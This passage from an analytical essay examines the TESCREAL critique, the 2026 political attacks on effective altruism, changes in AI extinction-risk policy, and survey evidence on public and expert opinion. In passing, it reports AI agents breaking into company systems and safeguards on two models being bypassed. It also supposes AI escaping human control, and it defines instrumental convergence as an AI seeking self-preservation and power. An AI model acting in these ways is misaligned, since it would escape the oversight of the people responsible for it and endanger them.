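The claim that the risk isn't real has to be supported by evidence about the technology. In 2023, Hayes told activists that AGI was about as close as the colonisation of Mars, and many critics of the industry thought the same at the time. That position is harder to defend in 2026, when AI agents can break into companies' computer systems. In June 2026, Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt and a critic of AI marketing, wrote about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had at first withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. People in the industry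 had told Masnick that it was a good and useful tool, though "not magical".

This evidence weakens the argument that powerful AI is only a story companies tell investors, though it doesn't prove that AI will cause human extinction. Critics can still say that companies exaggerate, but they should now also explain why software that can attack other software couldn't do more harm as it improves.

Whether talk of extinction diverts attention from present harm is a separate question, which researchers have tested in experiments. The organisations that wrote to Sunak had a reasonable complaint about Bletchley, because a two-day meeting has limited time. But their complaint doesn't make extinction unlikely, since even a real danger can take up more than its share of an agenda.

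Gebru, Torres and PauseAI agree that the race to build AGI is dangerous, but for different reasons. Gebru points to exploited workers and to systems that nobody can properly test, while PauseAI fears that everyone will die. Torres has moved towards PauseAI's view. In an earlier Truthdig article, which DAIR still links to, Torres asked whether AGI really threatened our species and advised readers to "look under the hood" of such talk, but Torres now says that the race would end in human extinction.

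Torres thinks the people building superintelligent AI could cause human extinction in two ways. They might lose control of the system, which then kills everyone, as Yudkowsky expects. Or they might keep control and create digital posthumans to replace humans, which Torres also counts as extinction.

Torres therefore agrees with Yudkowsky on the question that matters most to a legislator, whether companies should be allowed to continue. Torres can still argue that Yudkowsky wants the wrong future, and that longtermists helped to start the race they now fear. But Torres can't dismiss warnings of extinction as mere ideology while also warning of extinction. Campaigners who learned the critique from Hayes's podcast may remember hearing that AGI is science fiction, and be surprised when the planned institute calls it an emergency.

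### The attack on effective altruism from the right

The Trump administration's quarrel with effective altruism began with a dispute over the military's use of Anthropic's models. The company did not want the military to use them to make decisions to kill without human oversight. According to Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026), the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

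In a statement that was online by March 2026, and which the Effective Altruism Forum post *Department of War* reproduces, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". He said the company had used the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to force the armed forces into submission, and mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism". The statement concerned who decides how the military may use a product it has bought, not extinction risk. People with no interest in longtermism also object to letting machines choose whom to kill.

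Andreessen addressed the argument about extinction more directly in April, when he responded to the attack on Altman's home with a post about an "apocalypse cult". Torres also calls effective altruism a cult, but counts Andreessen as a member of the same movement. Torres wants to end a race in which Andreessen has invested heavily, so readers can infer almost nothing from the shared insult about what either would do.

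The government's campaign became public in mid-September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said a "Doomer Industrial Complex" wanted regulation and would handicap the United States. Trump told Huang that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

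Mathur reports a second, stronger post from 16 September, in which an account linked to the department published a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Mathur's article is a student opinion piece, which is weak evidence for an exact quotation, particularly as it also credits Andreessen with helping to launch effective accelerationism. The campaign itself is much better documented. In *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, published by Semafor on 17 September, Gold (2026) shows a post from the department's @DoWCTO account and says the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

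The following week a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House, and Curi and Caputo obtained a copy. The memo says that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that Amodei is at the movement's foundation, although he says he isn't a member. It accuses the movement of preferring foreigners to citizens and shrimp to families. It also complains that effective altruists put "future hypothetical people over the living", a criticism very close to one Torres has made for years.

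On 18 September, between the Pentagon's posts and the memo, Torres (2026) called effective altruism "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* and named Amodei among the very first effective altruists. Torres's main evidence was the movement's connection with Sam Bankman-Fried, the luxury its leaders enjoyed while boasting of modesty, and the roughly £15 million that one of its organisations had spent on a country house near Oxford. Torres and the adviser used similar insults but were not allies.

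Torres and the memo's author disagree about whom effective altruists should help. Torres objects that longtermists neglect poor people now alive for the sake of imaginary ones, while the memo's author objects to effective altruists caring about poor people in other countries at all. *misanthropic altruism*, published in the American political magazine Compact, made the conservative case more thoughtfully, arguing that a father naturally loves his daughter's smile more than a stranger's and that effective altruists treat this as a defect. This objection applies to malaria nets as much as to AI safety, and Torres has no reason to share it.

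The accusations about China conflict even more directly. From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) argued that think tanks connected with the movement had used their access to the Biden White House to promote a new AI arms race. From the right, Erwin's *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race* compared effective altruists to hippies who thought America could get along with the Soviet Union by destroying its own nuclear weapons. Each article could be right about some effective altruists, because a movement this large contains both hawks and doves, but neither can be right about effective altruists in general.

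The two sides also describe the movement's politics differently. Mathur describes nearly all the powerful people in the dispute as right-of-centre Americans. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of effective altruists placed themselves on the left. Mathur was referring to billionaires, whereas the survey asked ordinary members, so critics can cite whichever group suits their argument.

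The officials quoted in these reports attack "effective altruism" and "doomers" rather than TESCREAL. The full acronym would also cover Musk and Andreessen, who advises Trump. Singling out effective altruism lets the administration condemn people who want AI slowed down without also condemning those who want it sooner.

Nolan and Forlini think the campaign's purpose is to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation. They cite a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and suggest that hostility to AI had grown since the campaign began. A single poll can't show growth, but this one does suggest that many Americans disagree with a president who calls the risk a hoax.

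### What happened to extinction policy

Governments took extinction risk more seriously in the TESCREAL label's first year than ever before. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. President Biden had just ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute. If the critique was meant to keep concern about extinction out of official policy, it failed at first.

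Governments then weakened much of this policy. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The following month, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus to crime and national security. An election and heavy industry lobbying explain these reversals more easily than the spread of the TESCREAL label, which was happening at the same time. Those who prevailed also did not want to replace policy on extinction risk with the protections for workers and minorities that Gebru and Torres wanted.

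In September 2025, Newsom signed California's SB 53, a weaker law than the one he had vetoed. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. Safety advocates saw it as progress.

The federal government's record in 2026 is harder to classify. In June the administration put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after somebody found a way around their safeguards, and the company shut off access to both. Masnick pointed out that this treated AI models like weapons, and that investors who had accused Biden of wanting to ban powerful AI were now cheering. Three months later Trump called the danger a hoax. His officials evidently believed that a model could be dangerous if the wrong people used it, but rejected the idea that it could escape human control.

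By late September, Curi and Caputo were describing AI safety as a concern of both parties in Congress, but Trump refused to consider an international slowdown. In October he named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). One of the officials, Michael, had told Fox News in September that the push for AI safety came from a dystopian ideology.

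## Whether the critique changed opinion about AI safety

No published survey or experiment seems to have measured how many people have heard of TESCREAL, or tested whether reading about it changes people's views on AI safety. The best available evidence comes from studies of related questions among the general public, AI researchers, and people who belong to the effective altruism movement or work on AI safety.

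### How large an effect would have to be

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 5 per cent of American adults know the TESCREAL label, and knowing it lowers their support for AI safety measures by 20 points. If 60 per cent of other adults support the measures, 40 per cent of those who know the label do. National support is then 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 40 = 59 per cent, one point lower than if nobody had heard of it.

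An ordinary poll can't detect a change that small. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The poll had a margin of error of 2.9 points, so the difference between two such polls has a margin of about 4.1 points (2.9 × √2). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point fall, a pollster would need about 39,000 people in each of two perfectly random samples.

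The invented numbers are also generous, because their 20-point effect is about as large as that of a far more famous label. The American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2023) summarised a study, *They Only Hate the Term*, in which support for an antiracist school curriculum fell from 76 to 57 per cent when the question used the words "critical race theory". American politicians had been fighting over those words for some time, so many respondents already had feelings about them, whereas most people would have no reaction to "TESCREAL".

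Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. Five per cent said they had heard of longtermism, but that figure is probably too high, because 8 per cent said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. If only 1 per cent of adults really know the TESCREAL label, even a 20-point effect on them would move national support by only 0.2 percentage points.

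False claims would also spoil a simpler survey that compared people who say they know the label with people who don't. Suppose 1 per cent know it and another 8 per cent wrongly say they do. A 20-point difference among those who really know it would shrink to about two points across everyone who said yes. The researchers would have to ask people to explain the label.

An experiment would work better, because it doesn't depend on finding people who already know the label. Researchers could describe an AI safety policy to everyone, and give a randomly chosen half a summary of Gebru and Torres's critique as well. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference when support is around 50 per cent, the number needed in each group is

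(1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 × 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The study would be affordable and would show how the critique affects people who read it. A separate survey could estimate how many people have read it.

### The public

Political scientists have already run larger experiments on a related question, whether warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI does now. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three online experiments between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few introductory lines, about existential risk. Others read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group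 read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. One result from the second experiment suggested distraction, as people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, small enough to be chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so one result like that in the second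 experiment is not surprising.

This result is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't stop readers from caring about discrimination or unemployment. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it leaves open how such warnings affect institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

The experiments also tested only warnings about AI, not attacks on the people who give those warnings, so the results can't show whether such attacks persuade anyone.

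National polls show that support for restraining AI has not collapsed. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

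A poll asking whether AI is developing too fast would not show whether the critique changed opinion about AI safety, because Torres and Eliezer Yudkowsky would both say that it is. Someone who became suspicious of AI companies after reading Truthdig would give the same answer as someone who feared extinction after reading Yudkowsky. A useful poll would ask about something on which the critics and AI safety researchers disagree, such as how far people trust the researchers who warn of extinction, or whether regulators should put preventing catastrophe ahead of preventing discrimination.

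Surveys about effective altruism are more relevant, since the critique attacks it by name. In Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey, 12 per cent of adults said they had heard of it, but the figure fell to between 1 and 2 per cent when the researchers asked them to explain it and assessed their answers. Respondents were about as likely to say they had heard of a fake name as of Nick Bostrom or William MacAskill.

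Press coverage doesn't appear to have made effective altruism much better known. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes an April 2022 survey of 6,130 adults, conducted before the term TESCREAL existed. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* compares later polling with results from that spring and finds no dramatic rise in awareness by October 2023, when journalists had already published their first articles about TESCREAL. A small rise would be hard to detect because so few people know the term "effective altruism".

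Among the few people who knew about effective altruism in 2025, 65 to 70 per cent felt positive about it and 20 to 28 per cent felt negative. Rethink Priorities also gave people who hadn't heard of the movement a short description of it, which mentioned charities working on poverty, factory farming and risks such as AI. Of these people, 57 per cent reacted positively and 7 per cent negatively.

That reaction was slightly less positive than in the previous survey, in summer 2024. The drop was largest among Republicans, older people and those with less education. If the critique had caused it, the drop should have been largest among people likely to read left-wing magazines. Something else probably caused it, though the description left out transhumanism and eugenics, the parts of the critique most likely to put readers off.

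Campaigners who warn about extinction have had trouble rousing the public, for reasons that may have nothing to do with hostility to them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern grows more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They suggest three reasons, all of which would apply even to people who had never heard effective altruism criticized: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see themselves in stories about the end of humanity.

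### Other events that moved opinion

Even if a survey found a large change in opinion since 2023, it would be hard to attribute that change to the critique, because FTX, the accelerationists and the technology itself also influenced opinion in those years.

FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, collapsed in November 2022, four months before the acronym TESCREAL began to circulate. In the 2025 survey, 16 per cent of adults had heard of FTX and 20 per cent had heard of Bankman-Fried. The scandal was much better known than effective altruism, the movement he supported. People who knew of both FTX and effective altruism rated the movement lower than people who knew only of effective altruism (4.4 against 5.6 by the stricter test of awareness).

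The collapse may not explain all of that difference. People who remember FTX probably follow the news closely, so they are also more likely to have read Torres, who often uses Bankman-Fried as an example. According to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, only 13 of 233 people who had heard of effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when researchers asked what the term meant or where they had heard it.

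Accelerationists were attacking effective altruism throughout this period, and in September 2026 the Trump administration joined them. Americans who first heard that autumn that effective altruists were sinister probably heard it from an official or from a report about one. Three years before Gebru and Torres coined the TESCREAL label, Critch and Krueger (2020) warned in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a technical research agenda, that debate about existential safety could become politicised. They included damage to that debate in a list of hazardous social conditions.

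Progress in AI pushed opinion the other way. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the company, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Axios linked the alarm to a year in which AI had become much better at working alone, hacking and speeding up AI research.

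AP-NORC began its interviews about two weeks after that report, and the administration's posts against effective altruism appeared in between. Pollsters can't separate the two effects with a single poll. Opposing effects can also cancel out. If frightening news raised support for AI safety by five points and attacks on its advocates lowered it by five, a poll would show no change.

### AI researchers

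AI researchers are more likely than the public to have encountered the TESCREAL critique, because many work near people whom Gebru and Torres criticise and some know Gebru's research. Surveying these researchers with the same questions before and after the label appeared could show an effect on their opinions. AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, has come closest to doing this.

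Critch and Krueger quote a 2016 survey in which the median researcher gave a 5 per cent probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, from machines that outperform people at every task. In a 2023 survey, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median was again 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave much higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the 2023 figures, which come from 1,321 answers.

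The two questions are worded differently, but the medians show no sign that researchers had become less worried. The medians also did not rise after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that people may choose 5 per cent to mean "unlikely but possible", making it a poor gauge of small changes. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends the survey's methods against what it considers misunderstandings.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, gives a different impression. In June and July 2024, 99,516 people who had published AI papers were invited to take part, and 4,260 responses were analysed. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Three per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control (making AI do what people want). The most common answer was malicious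 use, at about 11 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation.

There is no reason to connect the survey's results with the TESCREAL paper, which *First Monday* had published two to three months earlier. O'Donovan and colleagues had no earlier answers to compare, so 3 per cent could be a fall, a rise or no change. Researchers hadn't adopted the priorities of AI ethics either, since only 4.5 per cent named bias. The survey is also more than two years old, and researchers who have since seen AI agents break into companies' computers might answer differently.

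*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that 77 per cent of the experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is consistent with the 3 per cent, because a researcher can take a one-in-twenty chance of extinction seriously and still worry most about fraud. Respondents to both surveys were self-selected, and the response rate was about 10 per cent in the smaller survey and 7.6 per cent in the larger.

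Some evidence suggests that a connection with effective altruism can reduce a researcher's credibility. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers distrusted AI Impacts' 2023 survey because of its funding from organisations linked to the movement. O'Donovan and colleagues likewise mention that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, although they mainly object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. These researchers may have picked up their distrust from Gebru and Torres, but they could also have formed it without the TESCREAL critique, since it is normal to ask who paid for a survey.

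*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also reports a small experiment of the kind needed to test whether the critique changed opinion. Participants read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings, one each by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose a little, but not by enough to rule out chance.

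Only 87 people got far enough for their answers to be useful, about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, a yes-or-no question could reliably detect only differences of about 42 percentage points. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading helps, but the test was still too small to show that such texts have no effect. A larger study could keep the design and replace one of the warnings with a few pages by Gebru and Torres.

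Such a study should also measure what its participants already know. In this one, 63 per cent of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to preserve itself and gain power, and safety researchers consider it basic. Probably even fewer experts have an opinion about AI safety's alleged descent from Russian cosmism and British eugenics than know this concept.

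### People inside the movement

Effective altruists and AI safety researchers are most likely to have read the critique, because it is about them. A survey could ask them whether they have read it and whether it changed their work, their donations or what they call themselves. It would also need to reach people who have left, because those the critique persuaded may no longer answer the movement's surveys.

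*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports that average satisfaction among the movement's members fell from 6.99 out of 10 shortly after FTX's collapse to 6.77 in December 2023 and January 2024. The TESCREAL label appeared between the two surveys, so the fall is consistent with the critique having hurt morale. But the fall was small, and members had also spent that year dealing with the consequences of FTX and the loss of trust in their leaders.

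People recruited at events would poorly represent the movement or its critics. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 50 per cent before the event began, ten times the median estimate among AI researchers in 2023. People who came to hear Torres would presumably start out just as unusual in other ways.

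The best remaining evidence is what people and organisations have said when they changed course. When Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, its closing statement blamed a long administrative conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, three years before the term TESCREAL existed. It was a coincidence that the closure came two days after *First Monday* published the paper that names Bostrom as a leading TESCREAList.

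Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, saying the new name reflected its growing work with other donors. The old name hadn't mentioned effective altruism either. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, came closer to dropping the term when she told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with effective altruism and thought the term somewhat outdated.

These explanations may be incomplete, because organisations have good reason not to credit their critics. An executive might well call the term outdated to avoid an embarrassing association. But by 2025 Bankman-Fried was in prison for fraud, and his case was a far better-known source of embarrassment than a paper in *First Monday*.

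Some people and organisations moved towards the concerns the critique attacks. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, while the first articles about TESCREAL were appearing, and said recent systems had convinced him that superhuman AI might be much closer than he had thought. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, decided to focus on AGI because it might arrive within years.

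Nathalie Maréchal came to take the critique more seriously, but her stated reason was the political power of the people it describes. Torres is the clearest case of an insider persuaded by arguments like these, though Torres turned against longtermism before the term TESCREAL existed.
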